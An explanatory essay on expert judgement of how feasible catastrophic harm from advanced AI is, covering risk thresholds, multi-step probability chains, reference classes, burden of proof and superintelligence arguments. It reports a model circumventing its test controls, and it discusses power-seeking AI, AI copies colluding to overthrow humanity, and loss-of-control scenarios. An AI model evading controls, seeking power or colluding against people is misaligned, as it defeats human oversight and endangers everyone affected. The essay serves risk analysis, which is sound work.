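# How feasible catastrophic harm from advanced AI is, and how experts judge it

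## What counts as a catastrophe, and what does it mean to call one feasible?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns harms large enough to kill great numbers of people, wreck economies or end humanity's control over its own future. Most of it deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of task. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders asked for a regular scientific assessment of the risks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. It reports robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

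The worst outcomes belong to that second group. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), Chinese and international specialists similarly concluded that fraud, false information and failures in critical systems already do damage, while the triggers and likelihood of a catastrophe remain uncertain. Two people can accept all of this and still disagree. One may think a catastrophe would be hard to bring about, while the other thinks it would be easy but that nobody will try, or that somebody will step in. They may also define catastrophe differently.

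### Four thresholds

Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated threshold of deaths or losses. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold, but four recur in surveys of experts.

The lowest threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, used it in the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). California legislators set a similar casualty threshold but a much lower damage threshold. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for large AI developers, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

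Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 272 experts a severity scale whose top step, "catastrophic", was one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Civilisation-scale harm to intangibles such as democratic norms also counted. An accident that killed 60 people would rank as "substantial", two steps below catastrophic, but it would meet California's threshold.

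The financial figure is $100 billion at both levels, so a purely economic disaster of that size would meet either definition even if nobody died. The lower threshold implicitly equates one death with $2 billion of damage, while the higher equates it with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

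The third threshold counts only deaths, not financial damage. It requires that more than a tenth of humanity die within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present world population. The last threshold is extinction, which means the death of all humans or, in some studies, a fall below a few thousand survivors. This is a far higher threshold than the third. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease fatal to 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive.

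Many writers use the term "existential catastrophe", which is broader than extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies it to any disaster from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia in which everyone survives. A forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and readers who substitute one for the other will misreport the forecast.

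Experts' estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe, as one survey shows. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030; in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the 62% is unconditional and the lower figures are conditional forecasts, which assume that one of these scenarios has happened. Even so, the 62% is about twelve times the estimate for the rapid scenario. A writer could therefore accurately cite this survey to report either that experts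 expect an AI disaster or that they think one very unlikely.

### Could it succeed, would anyone try, would others stop it?

Feasibility is whether an actor who tried could bring an outcome about, given stated capabilities and access. Likelihood is whether the outcome will happen. Vermeer's team at RAND kept strictly to feasibility: they asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would want to. Much public argument slides between the two, so it helps to write the relation down. For a catastrophe that someone or something brings about on purpose,

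P(catastrophe) = P(F) × P(T | F) × P(N | F and T)

where the vertical bar means "given that". F is the event that some actor has the means, so that an attempt left alone would pass the threshold. T is the event that an actor with those means tries. N is the event that nobody stops the attempt in time. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 20%, the product is 1%.

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a sceptic who could show that P(F) is close to zero would also have shown that the overall probability is close to zero, whatever anyone's intentions. Someone who shows that P(F) is close to one must still argue that the other two factors are high. Showing that something could be done is weak evidence that anyone will do it, and a long peaceful record is weak evidence that it is impossible.

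Each factor must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The abilities that let an AI system carry out a complex attack may also help it hide the attack, so the chance of stopping that system could be much lower than the chance of stopping attackers in general. Multiplying three unconditional estimates would then understate the risk. Analysts must also decide whether to count standing defences under F or N. For example, a well-secured computer network is harder to break into even when nobody is watching it. Either choice is acceptable as long as each defence is counted only once.

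Published versions divide the chain into different steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues with three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. The last factor covers both the attacker's success and the defenders' failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Wisakanto and colleagues grade severity and likelihood on separate scales, with six levels of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic.

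In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg instead break down the risk of extinction by the defences that would have to fail. They write the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then outruns the response and becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then defeats human resilience and kills everyone. Halving any one of these terms halves p, so they advise spending on whichever term can be halved the most times. For example, once a large asteroid has struck, g is close to one, so money spent on the response is largely wasted, but detection beforehand and food supplies afterwards could still help.

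Murray and colleagues instead aim to estimate the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Expected damage can still be high when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, if attempts are easy to make. A thousand attempts a year with a success rate of one in ten thousand would produce, on average, one success every ten years.

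This product also shows how AI can add to the risk. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper on hacking, distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger and better-defended victims). The comparison is essential because a system that repeats what any library holds adds nothing to the danger. California's law likewise exempts information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

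### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The formula above presupposes somebody who tries. Whether there is such a somebody, and who it is, depends on the type of event.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Its feasibility depends on the skills, money, materials and access of the person or group attempting it. A project that a state laboratory could complete might be hopeless for an individual, and the question about AI is how far it narrows that difference. Bengio and colleagues can answer this only partly for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and released them with extra safeguards, but it remains difficult to tell how much material barriers still hold novices back.

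Nobody intends the harm in an accident, so the rate at which something goes wrong replaces the chance that someone tries to cause harm. Feasibility then depends on whether systems are so tightly connected that one failure could spread until the harm passed the threshold for a catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's specialists cite a finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a small number of firms supply the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If banks come to rely on these firms for core activities, one interruption could hit many banks at once.

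Accidents matter most at the lower thresholds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI might cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, respondents most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, along with cyberattacks. Vermeer holds that none of the extinction scenarios his team examined could happen by accident.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues also count cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The actor is now the AI itself, and what it can feasibly do depends on its abilities and on the machines and people it can direct. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI which had permanently escaped human control could take as long as it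 liked to carry out its plans. If this is right, N is already settled when control is lost, and the hard step is gaining and keeping control rather than killing people afterwards. The argument rests on the substantial assumption that the AI could keep itself running for as long as its plans required. Permanent loss of control also doesn't have to end in mass death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

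Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. The World Internet Conference's specialists describe events in 2026, all far below any catastrophic threshold, in which AI models under test reached real computer systems outside the test. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, misconfigured test environments let the models out, which looks like an accident. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a model circumvented its controls, which looks more like a small and temporary loss of control. Saeri and colleagues had the same difficulty in their survey. One of their categories covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, and another covers dangerous capabilities that could do harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap.

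Competition between companies or states fits none of the three types, but it makes the other events more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues list it as a separate, structural source of risk because it pushes developers to release unsafe systems or to hand over control.

### Starting from capabilities or from infrastructure

A capability-based analysis starts from what an AI system can do. Researchers test the system, often on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI systems), and use the score to judge what harm it could cause. Companies' safety policies mostly work this way, requiring extra safeguards when a system reaches a capability threshold. These tests are practical to run, but Murray and colleagues say the method often leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm would come about. Hacking results illustrate the gap between test performance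 and real harm. The World Internet Conference's specialists report that leading models have carried out multistep attacks by themselves on practice networks without active defences, but cannot yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target.

An infrastructure-based analysis starts instead with the physical systems and human labour that a harmful outcome, or the AI itself, depends on. An analyst might ask who runs the power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and what would happen if they stopped. Vermeer partly takes this approach when he lists control over key physical systems and the ability to carry on without human support among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. Such an analysis can reveal obstacles that no test of intelligence would. It can also go out of date, because it describes the world as it is now, and a sufficiently capable AI might change it.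 Much of the disagreement about feasibility comes from writers trusting different starting points.

### Why ask experts at all?

For most risks, analysts start from how often the event has happened. Aviation has long records of flights and failures, and the American regulator can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI catastrophes at the higher thresholds have no past frequency. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that extinction would be unprecedented by definition. Murray and colleagues find little data even on the smaller harms that AI has already caused, though they allow that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. That bound is loose. If the yearly chance of an event were constant, ten years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above about 26% a year.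 There is little reason to think the chance is constant, because AI is changing so fast.

No accepted method turns a rising number of lesser AI incidents into a probability that a tenth of humanity will die. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, whose specialists caution that press coverage affects the totals. These are mostly cases such as deepfake fraud, impersonation and disputed automated decisions.

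Governments that act before they have good evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Researchers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know the subject. The resulting numbers are expressions of belief. Saeri and colleagues, for example, describe theirs as summaries of what a panel thinks rather than calibrated frequencies.

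Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is usually come from domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject of a question, such as virology or machine learning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The two groups can disagree sharply. When the same institute brought together people with opposed views for *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried participants were all domain experts and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

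Neither subject expertise nor a strong forecasting record fully qualifies someone to judge how feasible a catastrophe is. A machine-learning researcher may know what AI systems will soon be able to do but have no special insight into who would want to misuse them, while a virologist may understand the laboratory work but not the AI. Superforecasters have shown good judgement across many subjects, but on questions that resolved soon enough for someone to check the answers. Questions about a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 may take decades to resolve.

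## How are arguments that catastrophe is easy or hard built?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2070 today, so readers have to judge the argument behind it. Some writers break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Others describe a scenario and look for the point where it would fail, or compare AI with something that has a track record. Others argue about which side has the burden of proof. Optimists and pessimists use all of these methods, and each method has its own typical errors.

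### A chain of steps

Joseph Carlsmith set out the most detailed chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers one danger, that AI systems will seek power over people because something is wrong with their goals. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power. The chain has six premises that, if all true, would mean an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

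In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment collected superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
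| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

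Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises, rounded the result to 5%, and said he would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed these figures were precise. His low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

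A chain of premises is most useful for finding out where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, where their medians multiply to 42% and his figures to 21%. They were much less worried on the last three, where their medians multiply to 0.5% and his figures to 25%. They thought people could probably build dangerous AI but doubted that the failures would go very far, which the totals alone don't show. Part of the gap is about ethics rather than the future, because Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely an ethical question. Without that premise, the probability that humanity loses power is 5.4% on his figures and 0.5% on theirs.

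The chain also mixes feasibility with likelihood. The first premise is about what developers will be able to build, and the second is about what they will want to build. The fifth depends on both the systems' abilities and the strength of the opposition, which Carlsmith notes may include better defences and other AI systems. A reader therefore cannot use his 40% as an estimate of whether AI could permanently disempower humanity.

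### Do long chains make the answer too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at 75%.

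*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this case to warn against the whole method. It says a low starting figure might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but Silver more likely erred in the last two stages. A candidate who had already won four contests was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. Forecasters who know they must assume the earlier steps still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. They also avoid high figures such as 95% and forget that an outcome may not require every listed step.

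Correlation between steps can make it much more likely that all of them happen than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Suppose there are six steps and two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in the other a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each step, taken alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the true probability that all six happen is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%, which is 17 times higher. The steps are correlated because they share a cause. This can also happen in practice, as in the laboratory trial covered in the section on biological attacks.

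Nate Soares raised this objection to Carlsmith's chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is weak evidence against the objection because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across versions.

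Soares's figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he got about 69%. Changing the number of steps moved his answer by eight percentage points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart, so most of that gap must come from disagreement about AI. For example, Soares thinks that a system able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would rarely stop short of killing everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and was considering a revision to his fifth premise. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

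The way a writer frames the chain also matters. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so one false premise is enough for safety. Soares reversed this by making survival depend on several conditions. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that none of the three is strictly necessary, because people might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection that avoiding catastrophe until 2070 is not enough, and that people need to reach a state in which one is very unlikely, since a world unharmed in 2070 could still be in danger in 2071.

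Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone who refused to multiply the probabilities in that case would badly overestimate the chance. He suggested that writers who suspect one cause lies behind several steps should make that cause a premise and ask how likely it is. An argument compressed into one or two vague claims still depends on the same steps, but they are harder to see. For example, "AI will escape our control and destroy us" requires capable systems, bad goals, failed safeguards and a successful takeover, though it sounds like a single event.

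Vagueness can also raise an estimate when a writer says there are many ways for things to go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up the probabilities of many routes, each slightly overestimated, gives a total that is far too high. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 0.5%, the total is 5%. Writers usually call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the reader to imagine a large number instead of showing the sum. Pessimists can also misuse long chains. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, one character argues that people cannot safely handle two dozen changes on the first attempt, and the other asks whether that argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy too.

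Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes the earlier steps. One check is to also estimate the outcome directly and compare the two answers. The superforecasters gave 1% for all six premises together, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. This does not prove that any of them committed the fallacy. Some of the gap may have arisen when Good Judgment combined the forecasts, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians.

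### Looking for the point where a scenario breaks

An analyst can describe a path to catastrophe and ask what would stop it, rather than assign a probability. If a step fails, the analyst looks for a way around it, and if every version fails, concludes that the catastrophe is hard to bring about. RAND's extinction study, discussed in a later section, uses this method. Analysts who work this way have to be specific about physical obstacles, which a probability can hide.

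How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose analysts think a workable path has a 50% chance of existing, and that they would have a 20% chance of finding it if it did. If they find nothing, the probability that a path exists should fall only to 44%. If their chance of finding one had been 90%, the probability would fall to 9%. Analysts seldom know their chance of finding a path, and it may be very low if the attacker is an AI much more capable than they are. Carlsmith argues that people should hesitate to rule things out because they cannot foresee every option open to such a system, but that they should not assume it will have every physically possible ability.

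A workable path to catastrophe shows that catastrophe is feasible, not that it is likely. A described path may not even be workable, because a writer can pass over the hardest step in half a sentence. Readers may also find a story more convincing as details are added, even though each detail makes it less probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument. He felt that it described a very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that forecasts of that type are usually wrong.

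Hendrycks and colleagues use stories more modestly, to prompt readers to ask what might go wrong. They describe many possible catastrophes, some of which could not happen together. Safety engineers ordinarily do the same, because even an improbable failure can be worth guarding against. Readers make a mistake when they treat a collection of such stories as an estimate of the risk.

A scenario test tells us more when the analyst varies the assumptions. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith observed that stories in which one AI overpowers everyone else become harder to tell without speculative technologies and almost unlimited hacking ability, which shows how much they depend on those assumptions. He added, however, that dangers nobody can yet think of might be the largest category. A test is also informative when it finds an obstacle that every path has to pass. If a step fails on one route,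 an AI might take another, but a requirement common to all routes, such as keeping the power on, limits even paths that nobody has described.

### Choosing a comparison

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. If 3% of those cases ended badly, the forecaster can start at 3% and adjust from there. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, and it is often more accurate than reasoning from the details of a case. The method is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear which past cases AI resembles.

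Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected several candidates. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, and his question was how often something comparable to a superhuman AGI has caused an extinction or a similar disaster. These are his figures for a period of 50 years:

| What AI is compared with | Weighted average | Range |
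|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attack | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |
| AI systems to date, extrapolated from recorded incidents | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0–59% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Species that met a much more capable one | 6.7% | 0–67% |

The species comparison gives a risk more than 1,200 times as high as the comparison with known threats. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the method. He concluded that the risk is large enough to take seriously, but most comparisons do not make extinction more likely than not.

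Both kinds of argument rely on comparisons that may not hold for AI. The record of natural threats such as asteroids may be weak evidence that catastrophe is hard, because an AI could plan against the people trying to stop it. Arguments that catastrophe is easy compare AI to humans, who helped drive mammoths extinct, but people will design AI and can test it before they use it, and mammoths had no such control over humans. Hunting and disease, which helped to kill off other species, may also be poor guides to what an AI would do.

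Even within one class, the estimate depends on how the event is defined. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven have caused. If the relevant event is the arrival of any great ape, the figure falls to 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. If it is the arrival of any of about 450 primate species, the figure is 0.11%. The same extinctions support estimates that differ by a factor of more than 400. Carlsmith gives a reason to take the lower figures seriously, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

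The comparison with earlier inventions has a different weakness, because its result depends on how finely somebody divides up the history of technology. No invention has yet caused human extinction. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff started from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n inventions that did not cause extinction, this gives an expected risk of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) for the next one. Counting seven broad categories of invention gives 6.3%, and counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, which is roughly the range in his table. The estimate is also little evidence about feasibility, because people would not be here to count an invention that had killed everyone.

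Critics call this exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts some of the criticism but thinks the exercise still shows what a person must believe to reach a given estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction near one in six has to rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals, while someone who puts it near one in 10,000 has to treat AI as one more alarm like the others.

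### Who has to prove what?

The evidence on how easily advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is usually inconclusive, so a writer's conclusion often depends on which side they give the burden of proof.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who worry about AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the premises in several people's arguments about AI risk, attributes to him the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also holds that a claim nobody can test is not science, and concludes that talk of AI destroying humanity is unfounded speculation. The reconstruction shows an unstated premise, that the claim is extraordinary. The claim is extraordinary to someone who compares it with earlier technological scares, but fairly ordinary to someone who compares it with humans' role in the extinction of mammoths. Researchers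 can test parts of the argument for catastrophe, such as whether AI systems seek power in experiments, but only a catastrophe would test the whole argument conclusively.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must establish that their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it operates. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly hold that AI's benefits could justify the risk only if the risk were negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. The lowest average in Freitas-Groff's table is about five times that figure over a period half as long, so a developer held to this standard would fail on every comparison in the table before anyone had examined an AI system.

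The philosopher Huw Price gives the fullest case for an unequal burden of proof in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Institutions already treat some errors as worse than others. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For a risk to the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. People who want to dismiss the concern would have to show that the risk is lower than that, and Price doubts that they have.

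One objection to such a rule is that it would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But sceptics dispute those probabilities, so his reply will not persuade them. His rule is better understood as advice about what to do than about what to believe. High stakes are a good reason to investigate an unlikely danger and take precautions, but they do not make the danger more likely. The rule also requires weighing both kinds of error, and someone who expects AI to save many lives will give more weight to the harm from delay.

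A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's argument, complained that people treat a very high probability of catastrophe as extreme and a very low one as conservative. This default affects the estimates people give, even though a forecaster who says 0.1% claims as much certainty as one who says 99.9% and needs equally strong evidence.

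The two sides also want different evidence, so a result that persuades one may not persuade the other. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked worried and sceptical forecasters which future developments would most change their minds. The worried group mostly named progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies would be developed and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways.

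## Would an AI far more capable than people find it easy?

Writers who think an AI could easily cause a catastrophe mostly argue from its capabilities. They reason that a system much better than anyone alive at planning, inventing and persuading would overcome obstacles that seem formidable to people. One version of the argument assumes a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Another assumes only a very large number of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person.

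### An opponent whose moves nobody can predict

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argue that a superintelligent AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Much of the book addresses the separate question of whether it would try, arguing that a system built with present methods would have goals that leave no room for people.

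Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Someone playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that they will lose but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it unreasonable to demand an exact account of how humanity would lose. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would use technology that people had not thought possible, and they compare humanity's position to that of cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

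If an AI far more capable than people could find ways to cause catastrophe that people cannot, then people's failure to find a workable one is weak evidence that none exists. But this also makes the argument hard to test, because its proponents can answer any obstacle a critic raises by saying that a more capable AI would get round it.

*Why They Disagree* found four speakers who argued that if AI surpasses human intelligence, people could not control it, bargain with it or resist it, because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. A more common argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a "sufficiently capable" AI with bad goals would cause human extinction. This makes the feasibility step true by definition, since "sufficiently capable" means capable enough to overpower humanity, so the real question is whether any AI would be that capable.

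Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain than their reputation suggests. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". It also objects to single probabilities of doom, because people can give a high figure for different reasons. One may think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another that the world can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be nearly impossible to survive, but that governments could still stop anyone from building one.

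### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems with human-like abilities in research and planning have joined together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would do this and asks whether they could win.

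His answer relies on a difference in cost. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has trained one can afford to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that training the first system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could instead run

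10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

copies for a year each, or about 300 million. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards it as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run on less of it, and he thinks their number could soon reach billions.

The result depends on the accuracy of both inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the date he assumes. Using her central figure for running a copy, with nothing else changed, would cut the total to about 30 million. He says that adopting all her central assumptions would give more copies, because human-level AI would then arrive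 later. The calculation ignores memory and electricity, which also limit how many copies a data centre can run. But it understates the amount of work the copies could do, because a copy that never sleeps runs for about 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works around 2,000, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people.

Headcount is a rough measure of strength, since small organised groups have often ruled much larger populations. Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone should worry about those people, and so about the AI systems too.

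Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers, but he expects a large population of them to find some protection. That is a judgement, not a result of his calculation. Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from humanity's and cooperate with each other, because the total strength of each side then matters. But he assumed this cooperation at the start. If half of the 300 million copies worked loyally for people, the same calculation would give people a defence force of 150 million. His argument is therefore strongest where most AI systems are copies of one model, with the same faults, and weaker where rival developers' systems watch each other.

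### Does the chess comparison hold outside chess?

One part of the comparison holds well: it is possible to know who will win without knowing how. Chess players use a rating system called Elo, in which a player who is D points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The best programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best people, though the two rating lists are not strictly comparable, and a gap of 800 gives 99%. The formula contains nothing about moves. A player who thinks "I can't see how it would beat me, so it won't" is making a mistake, and it would be the same mistake to say this about a superintelligence.

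But the 99% comes from ratings, which summarise the results of enormous numbers of games played by programs and people. No superintelligence has competed with humanity, so nobody has a value of D to put into the formula. Chess shows that a person can be confident about who will win without knowing how, but it gives no reason to be confident that a superintelligence would beat humanity.

Chess also suits a machine unusually well. Both players see the whole board and the rules are complete, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn something true about chess from each one. An AI planning in the real world has to work from incomplete information, and it can practise only in simulations that are no more accurate than its existing knowledge. Outcomes there also depend partly on luck. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*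 (2025) that few real tasks allow machines to outdo people as completely as chess does. They think much of the error in forecasting elections, for example, is unavoidable, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

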